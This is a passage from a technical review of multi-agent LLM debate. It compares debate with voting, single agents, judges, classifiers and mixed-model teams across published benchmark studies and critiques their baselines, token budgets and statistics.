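If agents only counted answers, a lone right agent would usually lose, and the martingale argument would apply. Like Liu and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues add counts for answers that seem to survive a check. Suppose three agents propose a wrong answer and one proposes the right one. Leaving aside the reader's prior belief, the right answer wins if the check gives it over two more counts than it gives the wrong one.

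They tested whether agents respond to the quality of reasoning, using 50 stored debates for each combination of two models and two datasets. An agent read a peer's correct or incorrect reasoning, matched in length and with the stated answers removed. In all four combinations, the agent's odds for the right answer were at least seven times as high after correct reasoning as after incorrect reasoning. Arguments can still reveal their conclusions without stating them, but this result is better evidence that agents judge reasoning than a simple tendency to copy peers would be.

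In another test, agents that had started with a wrong answer read the original response of one peer that had answered correctly. On GPQA, this response swayed them about as much as two short messages endorsing the right answer. On MMLU-Redux, it swayed them more than three such messages did. A well-argued minority answer can therefore count for more than one vote.

Debate has only a few exchanges in which to recover an outvoted correct answer. Across four types of Qwen team and five benchmarks, the first exchange raised the accuracy of the vote from 76.1% to 78.1%, and later ones added at most 0.3 points. The share of questions with an outvoted correct answer fell from 7.9% to 3.9% after two exchanges and 1.1% after five, in some cases because the majority adopted the correct answer and in others because the debaters who held it gave it up.

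Having a debater with the right answer also isn't enough for debate to improve on the first vote. On MATH500, the right answer was present but outvoted on between 3.3% and 6.3% of questions across the four types of OLMo team, yet every type's final score was lower than its first-vote score.

### Teams built from different models

Combining different models is a more obvious source of variety than altering a model's weights. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) recommended it in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, which they later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*.

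The first tests covered five existing designs, including Du and colleagues' debate among copies and Liang and colleagues' two-sided debate, on nine benchmarks and four models, with about six calls per question. The main baseline was a single answer from a model told to think step by step. None of the designs significantly beat it in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and the two-sided debate did not significantly beat it in any. Self-consistency usually scored higher still.

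The prompts explain part of this result. Zhang and colleagues ran Du and colleagues' debate method without the instruction to think step by step. When they added it, the method's score on MMLU with GPT-4o mini rose from 74.7% to 84.1%, compared with 80.7% for a single answer and 82.1% for self-consistency. Over the seven benchmarks that allow a vote, debate with the instruction and self-consistency had nearly the same average scores, 80.5% and 80.4%.

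Their remedy is to choose the model at random each time an agent writes, with equal probability for GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B. An agent can therefore run on different models in different rounds. The table gives averages over all nine benchmarks.

| Design | GPT-4o mini only (%) | Llama 3.1 70B only (%) | Mixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate of Du and colleagues | 74.3 | 69.9 | 76.7 |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4 | 66.5 | 75.7 |
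| ChatEval | 74.8 | 69.6 | 75.1 |
| AgentVerse | 75.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |

Zhang and colleagues report gains of 2.7% to 8.2%, calculated as relative increases over the average of the two single-model debates. However, a designer with access to both models could use the better one alone. Compared with the better single-model debate, mixing models added 2.4, 2.3 and 0.3 points in the first three designs and lowered AgentVerse's score by 1.7 points. A single step-by-step answer from GPT-4o mini averaged 77.0% on the same benchmarks, slightly higher than any of the mixed debates.

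Combining the step-by-step instruction with a mix of two models worked better. This version of Du and colleagues' debate averaged 82.1% on the seven benchmarks that allow a vote, 1.7 points above self-consistency with GPT-4o mini. Mixing improved on unmixed debate mainly in general knowledge, where two models are more likely to know different things. It slightly lowered scores on competition mathematics and programming.

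Zhang and colleagues did not compare their mixed debates with a vote over answers from both models. As Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes, their nine-benchmark comparison of mixed and unmixed debates has no self-consistency baseline, and the self-consistency score used for the seven benchmarks comes from GPT-4o mini alone. Pooling the two models' knowledge could therefore produce the gain even without discussion.

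Ferreira and colleagues made that comparison, and voting scored about one point higher. The debating agents had a wider spread of temperatures than the voters, but that difference had an effect of at most 0.4 points in a separate test. In *M3MAD-Bench*, mixed teams mostly scored between the worst and the best teams of identical models, so adding a weaker model for variety often gave a worse result than using the best model throughout.

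### A judge or a cautious classifier

A designer can also keep the debate the same and change how the final answer is chosen. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) looked for correct answers that were still outvoted after the debate. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,754 questions from six benchmarks, exchanged answers twice and voted. The final vote was two to one on 686 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 of them. Choosing the correct side in every split vote would have raised accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%.

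He et al. had a stronger model, GPT-4o, read each complete debate and decide which answer was correct. They compared it with a small classifier, a set of decision trees trained on debates with known answers. When one agent disagrees with the majority, the classifier estimates the probability that this agent is right. It overturns the vote only if the estimate exceeds a threshold, which ranged from 0.60 to 0.94 depending on the benchmark.

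The classifier uses 22 features of the debate. Some describe behaviour, such as whether the lone agent kept its answer throughout and how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning. Eight are ratings of the arguments by GPT-4o, which is not given the correct answer.

| Final step | Votes rightly overturned | Votes wrongly overturned | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the lone agent | 175 | 511 | −19.16 |
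| GPT-4o as judge | 70 | 94 | −1.37 |
| Classifier | 39 | 9 | +1.71 |
| Classifier without GPT-4o's ratings | 32 | 7 | +1.43 |

The judge recovered more right answers than the classifier, but it also overturned ten times as many correct majority votes as the classifier did. It had some ability to tell when the lone agent was right, because the lone agent was right in 43% of the votes it overturned, compared with 26% of all split votes. But overturning a vote improves accuracy on average only when the lone agent is more likely to be right than the majority. The judge had to name an answer on every question and couldn't defer to the majority when unsure. A judge that needed high confidence to overturn a vote might have done better, but He and colleagues didn't test one.

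Their result also depends on labelled data. They chose the threshold for each benchmark using the same predictions they scored, which probably inflates the gain. The best single threshold for all six benchmarks gave a gain of 1.08 points. He and colleagues also treat the majority as right in all 511 other split votes. If both sides were wrong in some of them, overturning those votes did no harm, and the judge's true loss was smaller.

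GSM8K accounts for 11 of the classifier's net gain of 30 questions. The three models got only 70.8% of the 137 GSM8K questions right by voting after the debate, although GPT-4o mini alone scored 93.6% on this benchmark in tests by Zhang and colleagues. The low score may mean that the sample was unusually hard, or that the debate introduced errors that the classifier then corrected.

The baseline is a vote by the same three models after they had debated. He and colleagues don't compare the complete system with a vote on the models' first answers, or with nine independent answers, which would use as many calls as the debate. Their results support cautiously overturning the majority after a debate, but they don't show that the debate itself is worth holding.

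Delegating votes can also recover outvoted answers without debate. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) drew 128 answers per question from Qwen3-1.7B and divided them into 16 groups of eight. Each group votes for its most common answer. A group whose eight answers agree keeps most of its voting weight, while a divided group passes much of its weight to groups with similar reasoning.

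On 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions, this method scored 42.2%, compared with 40.7% for a majority vote of the 16 groups. At least one group had the right answer on 44.7% of the questions, so the method closed over a third of the gap between the majority vote and that upper limit. It needs a numerical representation of each text to measure similarity, but no answer key or further model answers. The baseline is somewhat weak because it counts every tie as an error and ignores how divided each group was. Comparing the method with a direct vote over all 128 answers would be a stronger test.

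### Telling peers how confident an agent is

Sakai and colleagues infer confidence from repeated answers, but agents can also state it. Zhu and colleagues trained agents to give a confidence score from 0 to 10 with each answer and to take their peers' scores into account. They combined this with a way of starting the debate from more varied answers. The agents in each debate were all copies of the same model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B, so the experiment doesn't test debates between different models.

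For the varied start, the program draws ten answers and keeps five, choosing as many different ones as possible. This raised the share of questions with at least one right starting answer from 79% to 91% with Qwen and from 74% to 90% with Llama. The gain comes partly from discarding repeated answers, which a vote relies on. If seven of ten answers are right and the three wrong ones all differ from each other, the program keeps all three wrong answers and only two of the right ones. The debate has more answers to choose from, but the right answer's share falls from 70% to 40%.

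Raising the temperature is a way to look for variety that takes less compute, but going from 1.0 to 1.2 didn't increase the number of distinct answers Qwen produced and made it less accurate. Sometimes it gave the same answer in Chinese or Korean.

The confidence training used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards. Agents earned rewards for right answers and for confidence scores that matched whether their answers were right. During training, they learned to skip the discussion and write only a final answer, so Zhu and colleagues added a reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical" to keep them responding to one another. However, agents can use these phrases without weighing their peers' arguments.

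The following averages cover the six benchmarks and count MMLU once.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of five | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Debate with varied start | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Debate with confidence training | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Debate with both | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| Varied start, training without confidence | 74.0 | 70.0 |

Both changes helped the debates. Comparing the last two rows is the best test of the effect of confidence, because both use the varied start and a form of debate training. Confidence added 2.0 points with Qwen and 0.9 with Llama. The varied start added little once the agents had confidence training.

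The comparison with voting is much less even. Five agents debating for five rounds make 25 calls, and the varied start adds five more, but the vote uses only five answers, all from the untrained model. A fairer baseline would use 25 or 30 answers from the trained model and weight each vote by its stated confidence. If that baseline scored as high as debate, the agents would still need to report their confidence, but they wouldn't need to debate.

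*Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) reports that Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of vote: an ordinary majority vote, one weighted by the agents' raw confidence, and one weighted by confidence adjusted to reflect how often the agents are right. The adjusted version did slightly better than the other two.

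## One agent against several team designs under a shared budget

A single agent that thinks for longer is a simpler alternative to debate than a vote among several agents. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one agent with five team designs, including debate, and gave the single agent and each team the same number of thinking tokens. On average, the single agent scored highest at every budget except the smallest.

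The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets in which each answer depends on a chain of facts. Tran and Kiela used only the MuSiQue questions that need four facts. The prompts contained no documents, so the models had to recall the facts. Two models were open, Qwen3-30B-A3B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran through Google's commercial interface.

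The single agent spends its whole budget in one call. In the sequential design, a planner breaks the question into steps, a separate call works on each step, and an aggregator writes the answer. The subtask design works on independent parts of the question in parallel. The role-based design gives the whole question to two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic. In the ensemble, several agents answer separately and a judge picks one answer. The baselines do not include a majority vote.

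The budget counts only thinking tokens, not prompts, messages or final answers. This favours teams, since their members have more to read. Budgets that also count the tokens agents read can give a different result.

### How two debaters share the tokens

In the debate, two agents answer independently. Each then reads the other's answer, criticizes it and writes an improved one. An even split of 1,000 thinking tokens gives each of these four calls 250. An aggregator then picks between the two improved answers. Tran and Kiela kept the aggregator's use of the budget close to zero where they could.

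The split need not be even. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi divided 960 generated tokens among seven calls in their two-agent debate:

2 × 192 (first answers) + 2 × 128 (rebuttals) + 2 × 64 (closing statements) + 192 (verdict) = 960.

Three voters would get 320 tokens each from the same total. The rebuttals used about 85% of their allowance, but the closing statements and the verdict used about 15% of theirs, so you can't tell from a token limit how much a debate will use.

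A limit of 250 tokens is tight for Qwen. With 10,000 tokens available, a single Qwen agent used about 1,300 thinking tokens on a FRAMES question. Under the 1,000-token budget, the single agent used 800 while the debate used all 1,000 on average, so nearly every debater must have been cut off before it finished thinking.

The prompts also made this a weak form of debate. Debaters shared only their final answers, a restriction that removed debate's advantage on MMLU in Du and colleagues' experiments. Both debaters used the same model and prompt at a temperature of 0, so their first answers probably matched on most questions. The printed critique template contains the opponent's answer but not the question, so the critics didn't see the question unless the program supplied it some other way.

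### Results at six budgets

The table gives average accuracy over the eight combinations of model and question set.

| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent (%) | Debate (%) | Sequential (%) | Roles (%) | Subtasks (%) | Ensemble (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 | 36.4 | 36.3 | 32.2 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 38.0 | 37.6 | 36.5 | 34.2 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 | 37.9 | 38.1 | 36.9 | 33.3 |
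| 2,000 | 42.1 | 40.3 | 38.9 | 39.8 | 38.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.0 | 38.6 | 41.7 | 39.6 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 38.7 | 42.3 | 39.9 | 42.0 |

Debate was the best team design at every budget up to 5,000 tokens. It trailed the single agent by 3.0 points at 1,000 tokens and by 0.6 at 10,000. At 100 tokens it led by 8 points, but no design can reason usefully with so few tokens.

These averages combine two different patterns, which appear when the open models and the Gemini models are averaged separately.

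| Thinking tokens allowed | Open models, one agent (%) | Open models, debate (%) | Gemini, one agent (%) | Gemini, debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26.3 | 28.4 | 31.8 | 45.6 |
| 500 | 32.5 | 28.7 | 45.5 | 47.4 |
| 1,000 | 34.2 | 29.1 | 49.4 | 48.4 |
| 2,000 | 34.8 | 31.1 | 49.5 | 49.6 |
| 5,000 | 35.1 | 32.1 | 50.2 | 51.9 |
| 10,000 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 50.1 | 51.8 |

With the open models, the single agent scored 3 to 5 points higher than debate at every budget of 500 tokens or more. Under the 10,000-token limit, Qwen's debates on FRAMES used 4,061 thinking tokens and scored 24.0%, while the single agent used 1,307 and scored 26.3%.

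With Gemini, debate led at five of the six budgets, but its lead reached two points only at the smallest. Gemini accounts for 86% of debate's overall lead at 100 tokens. The open models are the better test because their thinking stopped at the limit and Gemini's didn't.

### When the interface doesn't enforce the budget

Google's interface treats the requested thinking budget as a guide. On MuSiQue with a budget of 100 thinking tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro used 310 in a debate and 84 as a single agent. The debate scored 41.2% and the single agent 30.8%, but the debate used nearly four times as many thinking tokens. The debate also used 310 tokens when the budget was 500, which suggests that the interface applied a minimum to each call.

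Unequal token use doesn't explain all of Gemini's results. With a budget of 1,000, the interface reported fewer thinking tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro's debates than for the single agent on both question sets. Debate still scored higher on MuSiQue (44.4% to 41.3%), although it scored lower on FRAMES (63.8% to 68.0%).

The reported counts may themselves be wrong. For a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent with a budget of 10,000, the interface reported 1,687 thinking tokens, but the visible reasoning was only about 359. Tran and Kiela consider the reported counts inflated, though the higher count could be correct if the visible text leaves out part of the reasoning. They matched the requested budgets because those were the only quantity they could control.

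The single agent was also tested with a prompt meant to make it think more, by listing ambiguities in the question and comparing at least two interpretations before answering. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash beat debate on MuSiQue at every budget. Gemini 2.5 Pro was barely ahead of debate at 2,000 tokens (44.9% to 44.8%) and trailed it at 5,000 (45.5% to 47.0%). But on FRAMES, the same prompt cut Pro's score from 60.0% to 45.0% at 500 tokens.

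Tran and Kiela say that a single agent was the best system, or statistically tied with it, at every budget above 100 tokens. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, that is true only if the longer-thinking prompt counts as a single agent. Some of the published confidence intervals are also suspect. For example, the debate score at 10,000 tokens is 45.8%, which is outside its interval of 46.1% to 47.7%.

Faulty limits can hurt the baseline just as easily. When Ferreira and colleagues corrected a thinking limit that had lowered the results of eight of their models, the nine-sample vote's score rose by as much as 34 points for a single model.

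### What the information argument proves

Tran and Kiela offer a mathematical reason to expect a single agent to win. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single agent can read, including its own reasoning, and *M* the messages that a team makes from *C*. The mutual information *I*(*Y*; *X*) measures how much knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. Since the messages depend on the answer only through the context, a standard theorem called the data processing inequality gives

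*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*).

Suppose a question has four equally likely answers, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. A context that determines the answer provides 2 bits. A message that only rules out two options provides 1 bit, and an agent that reads only that message can only guess between the remaining two.

The same reasoning applies to accuracy. An agent with the full context could write the message itself, ignore everything else, and answer as the message's reader would. Its best possible accuracy is therefore at least as high as the reader's.

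The proof is sound, but it compares the best possible use of the context with the best possible use of the messages, and real models fall well short of both. For example, a single agent asked which two prime numbers multiply to 8,051 has all the information it needs, in the theorem's terms, because the question alone determines the answer, 83 and 97. The agent can still get the answer wrong, and a second attempt or a critic might help even though neither adds information.

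*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) illustrates this with a row of numbers that contains a single 1 in an unknown position. The complete row determines the position, but a procedure with limited time may not read all of it. If the row has 100 entries, reading 25 finds the 1 a quarter of the time and reading 50 finds it half the time, even though the row contains the same information in both cases. The paper concludes that the inequality is a starting point and "not a method-selection theorem".

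The inequality also gives the single agent no advantage when every team member can read the full question, because the question and messages together contain at least as much information about the answer as the question alone. The team can be at a disadvantage if some agents see only messages, as the critics may have done here. The argument doesn't apply when agents hold different pieces of evidence and no single agent can read everything.

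A message can be hard to use even when it loses no information. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) constructs a case in which a limited reader recovers the answer perfectly from the original context but does hardly better than chance with a compressed message, which contains just as much information about the answer but in a form the reader can't use. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) adds that a shorter message can make the reader use more computation. Both results are reasons to test whether agents can use a message format before counting the tokens it saves.

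### Damaging the agent's reasoning

If a single agent's advantage comes from using its context well, damaging that context should reduce the advantage. Tran and Kiela tested this on MuSiQue with Qwen and a budget of 1,000 tokens. They let the model think, then damaged the text of its thoughts before it answered. They deleted words, masked them, replaced them with random ones, or inserted irrelevant sentences.

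| Damage to the thinking text | One agent (%) | Sequential team (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 22.9 |
| 30% replaced at random | 24.3 | 21.7 |
| 50% replaced at random | 23.1 | 22.3 |
| 70% replaced at random | 20.0 | 22.5 |
| 70% masked | 22.0 | 23.1 |
| 70% deleted | 22.9 | 21.5 |
| 30 irrelevant sentences added | 25.6 | 23.3 |

The sequential team overtook the single agent when the program replaced or masked 70% of the text. It didn't when the program deleted that much, and irrelevant sentences made little difference. The team was probably stable partly because each step writes its result into a new message, which the program leaves intact.

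This supports the prediction only for severe damage and only for the sequential design, since the test didn't include debate. The experiment damaged the model's own notes and used questions without documents, so it doesn't reproduce the usual long-context problem of finding a few relevant passages in a large document.

### Teams that use tools

A team has little work to divide when the task is to recall a chain of facts. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested agents on tasks that involve searching the web, editing software and running commands. The work later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). The experiments covered 260 configurations, built from nine models, six benchmarks and five designs.

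The decentralized design is the closest to debate. Three agents exchange messages over three rounds, each taking up to three steps of reasoning and tool use per round, and then decide together. In the independent design, the agents never communicate, and a program joins their results without comparing them. In the centralized design, an orchestrator assigns work to three agents and checks what they return. A hybrid design adds some direct messages between those agents.

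Kim and colleagues gave every design the same task prompts and tools. They also report matching the maximum number of steps and the total reasoning tokens, which averaged 4,800 per trial. Other figures in the paper are hard to reconcile with this. The single agent could take 10 steps, whereas three agents with three steps in each of three rounds could take 27. The single agent averaged 7.2 turns and the debating team 26.1. They report 2.8 times as many successes per 1,000 tokens for the single agent as for the debating team. Since the two had nearly the same success rate, the debating team would have used almost three times as many tokens.

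| Benchmark | Task | One agent (%) | Debating team (%) | Team with orchestrator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial research | 34.9 | 60.9 | 63.1 |
| Workbench | Office software | 62.9 | 66.4 | 62.1 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8 | 34.7 | 31.9 |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8 | 33.2 | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2 | 49.4 | 50.6 |
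| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 32.2 | 27.8 |

The debating team averaged 46.1% across the six benchmarks, and the single agent averaged 45.5%. Without the Finance Agent benchmark, the team's average would be more than four points below the single agent's.

Financial research is easy to divide among agents. One agent can read company filings while another looks for regulatory news, whereas a single agent with few steps has to choose between them. Even teams that never communicated scored about 55% on this benchmark, a relative improvement of 57% over the single agent. Parallel work alone could therefore account for roughly 20 points of debate's 26-point gain.

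All the team designs did much worse than a single agent on PlanCraft, where each action depends on the one before. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into place and crafts the item. A team with an orchestrator split this task among three agents. One handled the recipe, another handled the inventory, which every agent could already see, and the third did the only necessary work.

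### Does the benefit end at 45%?

Kim and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. The number comes from a regression that predicts a system's success rate. The part that depends on team size has the coefficient

0.040 − 0.236*z*,

where *z* is the single agent's accuracy, measured in standard deviations above the average. The coefficient is zero at *z* = 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to an accuracy of about 45%. Above that point, larger teams are expected to do worse.

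Neither number is well established. The 95% confidence interval for 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and varying that number alone across the interval would move the threshold from about 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The estimate of −0.236 is no longer statistically significant when the analysis accounts for correlation between configurations on the same benchmark (*p* = 0.105). Kim and colleagues describe the single agent's baseline as the most robust result, but that term's positive coefficient means that every design does better on tasks where a single agent does well. It isn't evidence that teams help less on those tasks.

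The individual scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench do fit the rule. The debating team gained an average of 5.6 points in the nine comparisons where the single agent scored below 45%, and lost an average of 10.6 points in the nine where the single agent scored 45% or more. Overall, the debating team lost 2.5 points on average, less than the orchestrated team's loss of 4.2. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reports the 4.2-point loss for these benchmarks.

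However, each of those scores comes from only 20 tasks, and chance can produce the same pattern. Suppose a single agent and a team would each solve half of all possible tasks. If the agent happens to solve 12 of 20, the team will on average appear 10 percentage points worse, and if the agent solves eight, 10 points better. High single-agent scores are more likely than low ones to have been raised by luck, so they tend to come with smaller team gains even if the team's true benefit is the same everywhere.

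The rule was also less useful for predicting new results than its reported accuracy suggests. Kim and colleagues report that their regression picked the best design for 87% of held-out configurations. But on three newer models, it wrongly predicted each time that the hybrid design would be best.

### Errors with and without a central checker

Kim and colleagues also report that errors spread 17.2-fold in independent teams, 7.8-fold in debating teams and 4.4-fold in teams with an orchestrator. These numbers are estimates, from each run's token records, of the extra work caused by coordination failures. They don't mean that an independent team made 17 times as many mistakes.

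The effect on the final result was much smaller. Based on the paper's overall success rates, independent teams failed 1.18 times as often as a single agent, debating teams 0.98 times and orchestrated teams 1.01 times. The measure of error spread also didn't significantly predict success once the regression included the design's other features.

A more direct count of errors supports the idea that checking helps. Independent teams lost track of earlier information in 24.1% of cases, debating teams in 11.2% and orchestrated teams in 8.3%. They contradicted themselves in 16.8%, 11.5% and 9.1% of cases, respectively. Agents reading one another's work thus caught many of the errors that an orchestrator caught. Orchestrated teams had slightly lower error rates than debating teams but weren't more successful overall.

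*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared one agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic under a stricter limit, giving both systems the same total number of model calls. A program searched for good prompts for both. The team did not outperform the single agent. Matching the number of attempts at the task instead would have given the team two to three times as many calls as the single agent.

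### Agents that serve customers

The benchmarks used by Kim and colleagues give an agent the complete task at the start, with no further input from a user. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the 45% rule on customer service, where a user supplies information gradually. They ran about 7,950 conversations across airline, retail and telecom tasks, with another model playing the customer.

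The team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database, and an adviser on company policy. Yang and Shi considered having the agents debate between the customer's messages, but left debate out because they thought the choice of debate procedure would make the result hard to interpret.

All the team's calls shared one budget of generated tokens, including hidden reasoning. For each combination of task and model, Yang and Shi first measured how many tokens the single agent used per conversation without a limit, then set the team's budget at four times the 75th percentile. With Gemini 3 Flash on airline tasks, for example, the 75th percentile was 6,672 tokens, so the team's budget was 26,688.

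The team did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations that passed the main technical checks, and tied in the other. The weighted average loss over the 12 combinations in the main analysis was 28 points (95% confidence interval 12 to 44). About a third of the team's conversations ran out of tokens, and those conversations accounted for 74% of its average loss.

Only two single-agent scores were clearly below 45%, the threshold below which the rule predicts a team will help, and a third was close to it. In these three cases, Yang and Shi also ran the team without a token limit and tested a single agent that planned and reviewed each action under the team's limit.

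| Task and model | One agent (%) | One agent with review (%) | Team with limit (%) | Team without limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.0 | 36.0 | 12.0 | 34.7 |
| Telecom, GPT-5 nano | 32.7 | 27.3 | 19.3 | 22.7 |
| Airline, GPT-5 nano | 42.7 | 45.3 | 45.3 | 44.0 |

In the first row, the unlimited team caught up with the single agent but used 5.5 times as many tokens. On both telecom rows, the single agent with review did much better than the limited team, so the losses there came from dividing the work among agents, or from something specific to this team, rather than from planning and checking.

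A serious flaw in the team makes the second explanation plausible. Its orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and when it ordered a change to the data, the database agent carried out the order exactly as written only 25% of the time. Yang and Shi had required 90% in their advance plan. Showing the orchestrator the descriptions raised the rate to 72% in a small trial, but they didn't repeat the main experiment. Using a different simulated customer turned the tie on airline tasks with GPT-5 nano into a 10-point gain for the team.

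Yang and Shi measured each model's ability on the two kinds of task not being compared, so that a lucky baseline score wouldn't distort the result. The estimated benefit of a team fell as ability rose, but the trend was too uncertain to distinguish from no relationship. The experiment is good evidence against assuming that a weak single agent needs a team, but it can't settle whether teams become less useful as models improve.

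### Evidence on stronger models

The most favourable results for debate on newer models come from Kim and colleagues' held-out test. They ran BrowseComp-Plus on three models that they hadn't used to fit their regression.

| Model | One agent (%) | Independent team (%) | Debating team (%) | Team with orchestrator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45 | 35 | 48 | 48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36 | 40 | 50 | 44 |
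| Gemini 3 Flash | 34 | 36 | 40 | 48 |

The debating team led the single agent by 7.7 points on average, while the team without communication trailed it by 1.3. More parallel searching alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the gain. However, the team without communication is a weak control because a program joined its results without a vote. Each score also comes from about 100 tasks, and here too the designs may not have used equal computation.

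Gemini 3 Flash showed no such benefit on coding. The debating team and the single agent each solved 80% of the 20 SWE-bench tasks. On the 20 Terminal-Bench tasks, the team solved 55% and the single agent 60%, a difference of one task.

Tran and Kiela ran a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro on MuSiQue with the thinking limit removed. The single agent scored 49.1% and the sequential team 48.9%. The scores are nearly tied, but the comparison isn't matched, and the test didn't include debate.

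*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) didn't test debate either, but its results are relevant to choosing the budget for such a test. Across seven benchmarks, raising the budget above typical published levels improved frontier models' scores considerably on research-level mathematics, Humanity's Last Exam and cybersecurity, but much less on medical questions and software engineering. The benefit of sampling several answers in parallel also depended on the task and the budget. A debate could therefore beat a single agent at one budget and lose to it at another, as it did with Gemini 2.5. Researchers don't appear to have published a matched test of debate across several budgets on the strongest models of late 2026.

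## Two ways of pricing debate that give opposite results

Whether debate beats self-consistency can depend as much on which resource is measured as on the size of the budget. In 2026, two teams compared the methods over a wide range of settings and reached opposite conclusions. Wunderlich and colleagues measured the running time each method would need on a set of graphics processors, and found debate slightly ahead. Nguyen, Gupta and Le, in *Think More or Read More?*, gave each agent a fixed window that had to hold everything it read and wrote, and found that self-consistency matched or beat debate in 93% of their settings.

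### Running time as the price

A language model reads its whole prompt in one pass, so reading time depends mostly on the amount of arithmetic. It writes one token at a time, and for every token the processors must fetch all the model's weights from memory. Wunderlich and colleagues estimate the time for each stage as the longer of its arithmetic time and its memory transfer time. Their main model is Llama 3.1 70B, compressed to 35 gigabytes. They assume eight A100 processors that work on 16 texts at once, so each fetch serves all 16.

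By these figures, reading a token takes about 0.014 milliseconds and writing one takes 0.176, or 12.5 times as long. Much of the extra work in debate is reading, so debate looks like a much smaller increase when measured in time than in a plain token count.

The ratio depends on the assumption that the processors handle 16 texts at once. If they handled about 200, writing a token would take no longer than reading one, and the estimate would match a simple token count. The formulas also leave out the work of relating each new token to all the earlier ones. That work grows with the length of the text, so the estimates are probably too low for methods that read a lot.

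### What the extra running time buys

Wunderlich and colleagues tested many settings of each method on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro and plotted accuracy against running time. A setting is a poor choice if another is at least as accurate and takes less time. The remaining settings form the accuracy-cost frontier.

The table compares four of the settings with a single answer. Costs are multiples of the cost of a single answer. They assume the 200-token prompt and 300-token responses from the earlier example, and that debaters reread their own first answers as well as their peers'.

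| Method | Calls | Accuracy (%) | Cost in running time | Cost if output is 4 times the price of input | Cost if all tokens count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 1 | 64.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-consistency, 10 samples | 10 | 68.7 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mixture-of-agents, 3 models, 2 layers | 4 | 70.1 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| Debate, 4 agents, 2 rounds | 8 | 70.0 | 9.2 | 11.4 | 17.6 |
| Mixture-of-agents, 5 models, 4 layers | 16 | 71.4 | 20.2 | 27.8 | 49.0 |

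The "models" in a mixture are all copies of Llama 3.1 70B, and the last layer has only one copy. Rows two, four and five show the best score each method reached at up to about 20 times the cost of a single answer.

Debate uses less compute than ten samples only when compute is measured by running time. If all tokens count equally, it uses 76% more. That alone wouldn't make self-consistency the better method, because its accuracy had levelled off at around ten samples and more samples might not have improved it. The case for the small mixture-of-agents is stronger, because it matched the best debate in less than half the running time and uses less compute than ten samples on all three measures.

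These leads are small for a test of 1,000 questions. The 95% confidence interval for an accuracy *p* measured on *n* questions is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

which gives 67.2% to 72.8% for debate and 65.8% to 71.6% for self-consistency. Debate's lead of 1.3 points is about 0.6 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent, and the larger mixture's lead of 2.7 points is about 1.3. All the methods answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison could be more precise, but Wunderlich and colleagues don't report one. They argue instead that the pattern is consistent across neighbouring settings, a second benchmark (BBH) and a smaller model.

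Choosing the best setting after seeing the scores also favours debate and mixture-of-agents, because each has two numbers to vary while self-consistency has only the number of samples. As Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes, the margins come from comparing points on the frontier at similar costs. A direct test would fix one setting per method in advance and run each method on new questions.

### More agents, more rounds or a larger model

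Wunderlich and colleagues found that debate became more accurate as they added agents up to four, then less accurate beyond that. Extra rounds lowered accuracy with two agents and made no noticeable difference with more. On BBH and with the 8B model, more rounds helped in some cases, but the best debate always had two rounds. This agrees with the earlier finding that most of the improvement comes from the first exchange.

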